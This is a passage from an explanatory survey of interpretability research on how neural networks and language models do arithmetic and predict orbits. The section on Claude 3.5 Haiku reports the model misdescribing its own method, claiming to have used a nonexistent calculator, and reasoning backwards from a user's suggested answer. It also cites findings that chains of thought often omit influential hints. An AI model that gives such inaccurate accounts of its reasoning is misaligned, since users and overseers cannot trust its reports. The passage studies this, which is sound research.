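For 5 + 9, the extra factor in the pizza score is $|\cos 60°|$, or 0.5. This halves the score of every answer, so 2 still scores highest. For 3 + 9, the points are on opposite sides of the clock and their average is at the centre. The factor is $|\cos 90°| = 0$, so every answer scores zero, including the correct answer, 12. The same happens for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, where the correct answers are 8 and 10.

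Adding more frequencies would not fix the problem with 3 + 9 on a 12-hour clock. The numbers 3 and 9 are opposite again at every odd frequency, and at every even frequency the answers 12 and 6 fall on the same point, so they get the same score. An odd modulus removes the exact ties because half of an odd number isn't a whole number, so no two points can be exactly opposite. Every prime above 2 is odd, and Zhong and colleagues used 59.

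Some pairs are still nearly opposite on one circle, and using several frequencies does help with these. The main circles in the fixed-attention network had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that are 26 apart, the extra factor is only 0.03 at frequency 17, but 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. The network can therefore use the other two circles to determine the sum when the first gives little information about it.

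The network also had three weaker circles, on which each step was twice or half as large as on a main circle. Pairs of numbers nearly opposite each other on a main circle were close together on one of these. For example, doubling every angle on a 12-hour clock puts 3 and 9 at the same point. Zhong and colleagues think these circles form early in training to compensate for the weakness and that weight decay later makes them unimportant. In a partly trained network, removing one of them lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

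### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared this network with a transformer that had ordinary attention. Both reached 100% accuracy, so the researchers could not tell from the answers which algorithm each network used, and they used two other measures to distinguish them.

The first, gradient symmetry, compares the effects of small changes to the two embeddings. If a network uses only their average, the same change to the embedding of $a$ or $b$ has the same effect, and the measure is 1. In the clock algorithm the two effects usually differ, because each number's coordinates are multiplied by the other's.

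The other measure uses the score $L$ that a network gives to the correct answer. In the pizza algorithm this score depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and in the clock algorithm it doesn't. Distance irrelevance is

$$q = \frac{\text{average standard deviation of } L \text{ among sums with the same } a-b}{\text{standard deviation of } L \text{ among all sums}}$$

A value near 0 means that the difference between the numbers accounts for nearly all the variation in the score.

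| | Fixed attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient symmetry | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The last row comes from deliberately removing circles from the network. With only one circle left, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the numbers, as the pizza formula predicts. (The paper also gives 99.7% for the three main circles without explaining the discrepancy, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure of 91.4%.) Comparing each formula with the network's scores is a stronger test. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in those scores, and the clock formula explained 75%.

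Distance irrelevance can be calculated from the output scores alone, so someone without access to the network's internals could calculate it if the owner released the scores along with the answers. But it would be hard to think of this measure, or to know what a low value meant, without already knowing about the pizza algorithm.

To see what favours each algorithm, Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with attention set anywhere between fixed and ordinary. Those with attention closer to fixed mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and those with attention closer to ordinary mostly learned the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary was closer to ordinary attention, perhaps because extra width strengthens the other layers more than attention. The architecture didn't fully determine the algorithm, since after several tries the researchers got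 a very wide transformer with ordinary attention to learn the pizza algorithm.

This map leaves out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that passed a strict test for circularity. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve. Zhong and colleagues left these for later work, so they understood only two of the solutions that reached full accuracy, the clock and the pizza.

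### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the two remainders together identify the number.

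In their account, each frequency supplies such a clue. On a 66-hour clock, a wave of frequency 11 has the same height at all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6, so it sorts the numbers into exact groups. On a 67-hour clock, the groups are blurred. A unit responds most strongly to one number and less strongly to others near it on the circle for that frequency. McCracken and colleagues call these blurred groups approximate cosets and the procedure the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. A network narrows down the answer by combining several blurred clues, whether it gets each one by multiplying or averaging.

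The theory predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If the frequencies are chosen at random, the correct answer has at least an even chance of beating every other by a tenth of the maximum score with four frequencies on a 113-hour clock, or twelve on a million-hour clock. As predicted, the number of frequencies in trained networks grew logarithmically with the size of the clock. McCracken and colleagues also replaced the first-layer units with simple waves in networks with one to four layers, and accuracy held up across a wide range of training settings.

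The theory's weakness is that it excludes very little. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any unit that computes a sine wave satisfies their definition of an approximate coset. It is a substantial finding that units in so many different networks compute sine waves, but given that finding, calling the result a remainder algorithm adds less than it seems to. In an appendix, they also place their algorithm at Marr's computational level. If it belongs there, the clock and the pizza could still differ at his algorithmic level.

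*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, goes further and concludes that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally in practice. The researchers looked at the inputs to the first layer of ReLU units, both in networks they had trained and in two that Zhong and colleagues had released. In the supposed clock network, these inputs filled a disc, as they did in the pizza network. They should have lain on a circle if attention had already added the angles.

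This is good evidence against the idea that attention does all the multiplying in that network. It doesn't contradict most of what Nanda and colleagues found, because they took their main measurements after the ReLU units, where the sines and cosines of $w(a+b)$ were present. It also doesn't show that the two kinds of network are the same. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied the two measures from *The Clock and the Pizza* to their own networks, the results overlapped a lot, but the groups differed significantly on both measures, and strongly on gradient symmetry. They also used much weaker weight decay than Zhong and colleagues, which could have affected what the networks learned.

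### Same at one level, different at another

Part of this dispute is about how much detail to include in a description. Suppose two loops add the numbers from 1 to 100, one counting up and the other counting down. They are the same algorithm if we describe both as "add each number to a running total", but not if we describe them step by step. If each skips its first addition, the loop that counts up gives 5,049 and the one that counts down gives 4,950. The short description is enough to explain why both are slow when there are many numbers to add, but we need the longer one to explain the two wrong answers.

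Whether two networks use the same mechanism therefore depends on the level of description. All the networks that reach full accuracy compute the same function. Many of them also combine waves of a few frequencies, which explains how they can correctly compute sums that were not in their training data. Whether a network multiplies or averages matters for predicting which sums it will get wrong when some of its circles are missing.

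Two networks can use the same algorithm but different numbers of units. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add on a 31-hour clock. In ordinary training, some units have much larger gradients than others. When the researchers made the gradients equal in size, the effective number of units in use in the first hidden layer rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256, and test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. They checked both networks and found the same wave-based algorithm, not the pizza algorithm.

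The network that spread its work over more units was more robust when the researchers deleted units at random. The more concentrated network learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using units that had been idle. Knowing the algorithm alone would not have been enough to predict either result. An engineer who wants to shrink or retrain a network needs to know its circuit, the particular units that carry out the algorithm, but someone asking why the network generalises at all may not.

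### Why large models are harder

Nanda and colleagues stress that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their progress measures apply to small networks on one task. They could run the network on all 12,769 possible inputs, which nobody can do with a large language model. They could also use a standard mathematical tool, the Fourier transform, to break the network's activations into waves, which happened to be the parts the network used. Nobody has a comparable tool for a large model's knowledge of law or its understanding of jokes. Large models also contain many circuits, which may share units, so removing one part can disturb several abilities. Even when a large language model does arithmetic, it uses a network trained mainly for text.

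Even modular addition is not fully understood. McCracken and colleagues found that a network with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding uses every available frequency, while adding another layer or a learned embedding cuts the number to a handful. They don't know why, or how many units each frequency needs. The clock was the only algorithm described for these transformers until Zhong and colleagues changed the attention and found another. The accuracy of the earlier networks had not suggested that a second algorithm existed.

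## A language model that adds one way and describes another

Unlike a network trained only on modular addition, a language model can be asked how it got its answer, and researchers can compare its reply with what they find inside it. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published two papers that allow this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model it had released the previous October. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to a range of tasks, including the sum 36 + 59.

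### Building an attribution graph

A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so its activation is hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million replacement units, called features. Its training penalised both inaccurate imitation and the use of many features at once, so only about 235 are active on an average token. Features are usually easier to label than the original units. For example, one might respond to mentions of Texas and another to numbers that end in 6.

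The transcoder's imitation has a normalised error of about 22%. For each prompt, the researchers add the missing part back as "error nodes", which they can't interpret. They also copy the original model's attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may use a different mechanism.

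With the attention pattern fixed, the contributions of earlier features to a later one simply add up. The direct contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature for "ends in 6" has an activation of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a later feature. It contributes 2. If the feature for "ends in 9" contributes 3 and nothing else contributes, the later feature's total input is 5. An attribution graph shows the active features as nodes and these contributions as arrows leading from the prompt to the answer.

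Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program removes the parts with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

The resulting graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers reverse the sign of a group of features in that model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. They fix their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they can't adjust the labels or groups to suit the results. Across pairs of features, the predicted influence and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72. The predictions were fairly accurate one layer after a change, but the errors grew considerably over further layers.

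Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from the successes. The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. Anthropic later open-sourced circuit-tracing tools. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, describes replications and extensions of the method by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic. But the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the addition study on the same model.

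### Three paths to 95

To find out what each feature does when the model adds, the researchers plotted its activation for all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, because it responds to 36 + 56, 37 + 55 and so on. A feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" appears as a grid.

The graph for 36 + 59 has three main parallel paths. The first computes the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates another for "the sum ends in 5". The pair feature is effectively a memorised entry in the addition table for one-digit numbers. The second path estimates the size of the sum, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The third path is moderately precise and helps narrow the estimate.

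The estimate and the last digit together determine the answer. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the right one is the closest to the estimate as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the answer is 95. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85, because 89 is closer to 85 than to 95.

The pair features are there because a unit, which becomes active only when its total input passes a threshold, can't recognise a sum in one step. Suppose we want a unit that is active whenever two numbers add up to 5, and let $g$ and $h$ be what the first and second numbers contribute to its total. Then

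$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)]$$

The left side contains the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, and the right side contains the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If both totals on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must too, so the unit would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, which the pair features provide.

Ameisen and colleagues then intervened on the paths. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. They warn against reading much into the particular digits. The changes in later features are more informative. Suppressing either last digit weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and suppressing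 the rough sizes of the two numbers did the opposite.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text with no plus sign. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model has therefore learned something more general than a stored answer to "36 + 59".

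### Carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the sum in one word, then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When the researchers traced how the model produced 95 in this longer prompt, they found the same kinds of features as before.

The model's explanation is partly right, since one path does look up the last digit of 6 + 9. But in the schoolbook method, the tens digit depends on the carried 1, and there is no need to estimate the sum. The model's estimate of 92 stayed largely intact when the researchers disrupted the last digits.

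The answer of 98 doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. Swapping in the feature for 1 and 2 would be a better test, because it removes the carry. The schoolbook method would then give 83, whereas combining an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 3 would give 93. The graph is also incomplete, so it can't rule out a carrying mechanism that plays a small part.

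Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, mostly written by people who were taught to carry. It learned to add because training strengthened whatever weights gave the right answer. Neither process requires the explanation to match the method.

### Heuristics and helices

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with public weights: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's activation with its value from another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. The components with large effects formed the circuit. To check the circuit in Llama3-8B, they replaced everything outside it with average activations.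 On a scale where the full model scores 1 and a model with every component averaged scores 0, the circuit scored 0.96.

About 200 units (1.5%) in each of the middle and late MLP layers were enough for a high score. Many of them follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. If another unit raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raised the scores of numbers from 140 to 165, then 158 would be the only number whose score all three raised. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both memorisation and a robust algorithm.

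A program matched 91% of the most important units to at least one type of heuristic. A high figure was easier to reach because an overlap of just over 60% between a unit's strongest responses and the heuristic was enough for a match, and because the researchers had defined the types after looking at the units' activation patterns.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 two-number sums correctly. They began with how the models represent numbers and found that a combination of a straight line and several circles fits well:

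$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The line takes one quantity and each of the four circles takes two, which makes nine. The line represents a number's size. The circle with period 10 puts all numbers with the same last digit at the same point, and the circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. A line combined with one circle is a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalised helix.

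According to "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition", a few attention heads in GPT-J copy the helices that represent the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers read out the answer. The paper identifies this process with the clock algorithm, which adds numbers by rotation.

To test the representation, they ran GPT-J on a different problem and replaced its activations for one number with those the helix formula gives for the number they wanted. The table shows how much this raised the score of the correct answer at the best layer, alongside results for the number's actual activations, the nine directions in which activations vary most, and a polynomial with nine terms.

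| Problem | Actual activations | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix recovers about 86% of the effect of the actual activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result isn't just due to the formula's flexibility. The helix does less well on multiplication and division, which probably use some structure that it doesn't capture.

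Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models can't explain why one group found heuristics and the other found trigonometry. Their findings differ mostly because they looked in different places. We can describe a unit that responds to sums ending in 5 as a heuristic, based on what it does, or as part of a wave with period 10, based on the numbers it works with. Ameisen and colleagues consider both accounts broadly compatible with what they found in Claude, though they note that some important features, such as those for sums beginning with 9, don't fit into waves.

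The groups disagree about whether the models use an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark take the helix for $a + b$ as compelling evidence of the clock, but the helix is the output of the MLP layers and doesn't show how they compute it. The pizza algorithm, which averages points instead of rotating them, also ends with waves that depend on $a + b$. On the other side, "estimate the size, look up the last digit and combine them" is a step-by-step procedure, even if many narrow rules carry it out. GPT-J and Pythia get around a fifth of the sums wrong, and the pattern of these errors could help distinguish the two explanations. A collection of rules should fail most where few of them apply, whereas there is no obvious reason for a rotation to work better on some pairs of numbers than others.

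In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe newer evidence from Feucht and colleagues for a general procedure. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 units in one layer for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked for the month eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6 using circular representations suited to decimal numbers, and later layers convert 14 into February. A single addition mechanism explains this reuse more easily than separate rules for each kind of question.

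### People's explanations of themselves

People also misreport how they reach their answers. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with common beliefs about what causes such behaviour, rather than by observing their own minds. Lindsey and colleagues similarly attribute the model's description of carrying the 1 to its training text.

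In 2017 Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, used such findings to question demands for machines that explain themselves. He said that people make a decision first and then generate an explanation, which may not be the true one. He suggested that machine learning could have the same problem if engineers trained one system to give answers and another to explain them. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives both the answer and the explanation with a single network, and its explanation was still wrong.

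The comparison with people has limits. Nisbett and Wilson showed that position influenced shoppers as a group, but they couldn't trace any one shopper's choice. The accuracy of people's reports also varies. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people report more accurately when they think aloud during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards. A language model's closest equivalent to thinking aloud is the chain of thought it writes before it answers.

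### Reasoning written before the answer

An explanation written after the 95 can't have helped produce it, but a chain of thought written before an answer can help, because the model processes its own earlier text as it continues. Queloz and Beckmann point out that a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, and that writing intermediate steps lets it do more before it answers. When a problem needs those steps, the text is part of how the model reaches its answer, though it may still omit other parts of the process or include a reason that had no influence.

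Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasoning in three cases. When it needed the square root of 0.64, it computed the square root of 64, as its text implied. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and the model seemed to be guessing.

In the third case, the problem was to find a cosine and multiply it by 5, and the prompt included a person's answer of 4. The model worked backwards from that answer and gave the cosine as 0.8, because 0.8 × 5 = 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, the model kept to the correct answer regardless of the suggestion. These examples are artificial, and the graphs don't show why the model paid attention to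 the suggestion.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often models leave out such an influence. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and looked at cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, so readers can't rely on a chain of thought to mention everything that affected an answer. These results are weaker evidence about harder problems that a model can't solve without writing out the steps, because it has to put more of its working into the text. Both models are also much less capable than those of 2026.

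Some evidence from 2026 supports a closer link between text and process. Queloz and Beckmann report that Venhoff and colleagues divided a reasoning model's chains of thought into a few kinds of move, such as planning, checking and backtracking. Each kind had its own activation pattern, which already existed in the base model, the version not yet trained to reason. When a simple classifier chose the next move and adjusted the base model's activations to match, most of the performance gap between the two models disappeared. So a passage that looks like checking seems to reflect a distinct internal state. These results don't show whether the reasons given in the passage are the real ones, which the hint experiments tested.

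### Can a coalition of heuristics understand addition?

In their earlier paper, Beckmann and Queloz described three levels of understanding in language models. The lowest is having concepts, the next is connecting them into facts about the world, and the highest is having a compact circuit that captures a principle and makes memorised facts unnecessary. Claude's addition doesn't fit the highest level very well, since it combines a memorised table of digits with rough estimates.

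Their 2026 paper argues that such mixtures are normal in language models, which they call "polyphonic", meaning that many mechanisms of uneven reliability jointly produce an output. They compare the model to a jury with a new panel every day, where each panel reads the notes left by earlier panels and adds its own. The jury delivers one verdict even though no juror knows the whole case.

On this view, finding a crude heuristic inside a model isn't enough to show that it lacks understanding. An estimate of 92 is wrong by itself, but it gives the right answer when combined with the last digit. Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands what it is doing when its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal parts that reflect the structure of the task closely enough to be reliable. The particular case must also activate these parts correctly, and they must control the output.

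Different parts of a model can perform the same task. Queloz and Beckmann cite *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), in which twenty searches of the language model GPT-2 found several circuits that overlapped little and could each perform the same task. A model can also fail at a task despite containing a reliable mechanism for it. Rai and colleagues found models that made mistakes in balancing brackets because unreliable mechanisms had more influence on the output than reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

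Queloz and Beckmann also treat performing a task and explaining it as separate capacities, which may depend on different circuits. Mancoridis and colleagues give an example from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When asked whether those words rhyme, it correctly said no. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "Potemkin understanding", meaning the appearance of understanding with nothing behind it. Queloz and Beckmann reply that there was something behind it, because the model could explain the scheme and recognise the mistake. The outputs alone can't show whether the model lacked the means to apply the rule or had them but failed to use them.

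One objection is that human brains also rely on many mechanisms at once. Queloz and Beckmann accept this, but say that in people the abilities to do something and to explain it usually go together, so one is reasonable evidence of the other. The stocking experiment is weaker evidence against this reply than it appears, because the shoppers were explaining a preference, whereas people who add on paper can generally describe the steps they took.

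It is also hard to decide what counts as sound. If "sound" only means reliable, the definition is only about performance, which it was supposed to go beyond. Queloz and Beckmann avoid this by requiring the circuitry to match the structure of the task. For addition, this means that the table of last digits must be right and the estimate must be close enough. Hardly anyone could write down the equivalent for a difficult medical diagnosis, and Queloz and Beckmann concede that the largest models are too complex to reverse-engineer in full. They suggest gathering partial evidence about particular tasks instead.

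Sceptics could also describe all of this without using the word "understanding", as an engineer might by reporting only which circuits are reliable and on which inputs. Queloz and Beckmann answer that anyone who distinguishes trustworthy from untrustworthy pattern-matching has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name. If they are right, much of the disagreement is about what to call that distinction.

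Claude's reply correctly explained how to add 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it misdescribed how the model had added them. Even if understanding requires the ability to explain, this is a failure of self-knowledge rather than a failure to understand addition. It matters in practice because a user who checks the explanation hasn't checked the method the model used. Carrying works for every pair of whole numbers, but the model's method works only when its estimate is close enough.

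## Transformers that predict orbits with and without Newton's law

Astronomy has a well-known case of two methods that agree on one task but differ in how far they extend. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His laws predict where a planet will be with great precision, but they don't explain why orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later gave the force between two bodies:

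$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from this law and Newton's laws of motion. The law also covers problems that don't involve ellipses, such as how much a rock weighs on the moon.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained only to predict orbits had made the same step. Researchers often phrase this question as whether a network has a "world model", a term with no agreed definition. Vafa and colleagues use it to mean a set of states and a rule that assigns every input to one of them. The state of an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine where the planet goes next. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa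 says the team was asking whether AI had made this step so far, not whether it could.

### Accurate orbits and poor forces

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and ignored the planets' pull on one another. They recorded positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. Each coordinate ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun). They divided this range into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, because this worked better than giving the network continuous coordinates. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

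The transformer predicted held-out orbits very well. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, was above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position. At the longest horizon it was 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, about 1,100 times smaller, though the uncertainty was nearly as large as the estimate. (The paper gives this horizon as 100 steps in one place and 10 in another.)

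Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to output the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly. For comparison, they built an "oracle", a simple program that received the true state and based its answer on the two most similar states with known forces. The oracle predicted the forces well.

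The oracle shows that a few known forces are enough for a method that is given the state, but it doesn't show that a network could infer the whole state from positions. Positions reveal very little about a planet's mass, which hardly affects its orbit because a heavier planet is pulled harder but is also harder to accelerate. The researchers handled this by rescaling the forces in each orbit. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they instead included two known forces from each test system in the training data, so that only the planet's distance from the star still varied within a system.

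The larger test applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of the transformer's predictions. The search could combine the masses and the distance using addition, multiplication, reciprocals, exponentials, sines and cosines.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\times\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
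| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of these formulas don't contain the distance, although the true force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

The table is good evidence that the transformer's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but it doesn't show that the network switches between five other laws. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample, which they call a "galaxy". But each sample was a random draw of 1,000 points from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. Symbolic regression always returns the best formula it can find, so if the predictions follow no short formula, the result is likely to change from draw to draw.

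### The inductive bias probe

A network might organise its inputs by state but still have trouble with force in particular, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It fits a network to many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state, then checks how the network extrapolates from each one to new inputs.

One of their examples is a walker on a line of five positions, who starts at position 1 and can step right, step left or stay. The input is a list of moves and the state is the walker's current position. Consider four inputs:

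- $x_1$: right (position 2)
- $x_2$: stay, right (position 2)
- $x_3$: right, right (position 3)
- $x_4$: right, stay, right (position 3)

The experimenter gives each position a random label, 0 or 1, and builds a small dataset of other move lists with those labels. The experimenter then fine-tunes a copy of the network on this dataset, records its outputs for $x_1$ to $x_4$, and repeats this with new labels and a fresh copy. The researchers used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.

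Suppose that the network had learned only whether a list contains more than one move. It would then give one answer for $x_1$ and another for the other three inputs. With four datasets, the outputs might be:

| Label of position 2 | Label of position 3 | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

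Two formulas summarise such a table. R-IB measures whether the network respects the state, by treating inputs in the same state alike. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between states:

$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{m_D(X_i) = m_D(X_j)\} \mid \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\right]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{m_D(X_i) = m_D(X_j)\} \mid \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\right]$$

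Here $m_D(X)$ is the output for input $X$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(X)$ is the state of $X$. The term $\mathbf{1}\{\ldots\}$ is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over datasets and pairs of inputs.

In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are in the same state but match in only two of the four datasets, while $x_3$ and $x_4$ match in all four, so R-IB is 6/8, or 0.75. The four pairs in different states match in 12 of 16 cases, so D-IB is 0.25. A network that used the walker's position would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because two positions get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that a perfect score is 1. Both measures are needed, because a network that always answered 0 would have a perfect R-IB.

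The version for orbits must handle continuous outputs and states. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on random linear functions of the state and compared its predictions with those of an oracle given the state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states. Simplifying the problem to two bodies of similar mass didn't help.

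### Othello and the walker

Vafa and colleagues also tested five kinds of network on the walker and on the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing pieces on an 8-by-8 board. The networks received only the list of squares played, so they had to infer the state of the board. After training, every network's top prediction was a legal move in more than 99% of Othello positions and was always legal in the walker problem.

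The probe scores were much lower. On the walker problem with a line of five positions, the transformer had an R-IB of 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68. The best network, an LSTM (an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time), scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were high when the line had two positions but fell as the researchers added more. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62.

All five kinds of network were worse at telling two Othello boards apart when both allowed the same next moves. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for these pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. A network fine-tuned to output the whole board often made mistakes but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. This makes sense because predicting the next move requires only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal. This pattern of errors is more informative than a low score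 because it shows what the network used instead of the full state.

The paper is less convincing when it claims that networks with better probe scores also do better on new tasks. The researchers tested the networks on three new questions about the board, such as whether black had more pieces along the edges. They reported correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between performance and a combined score, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), but left out the signs. The published figures for all ten networks, five pre-trained and five not, give a correlation of −0.96 between the combined score and accuracy on the edge question, which means that networks with better scores tended to do worse on it.

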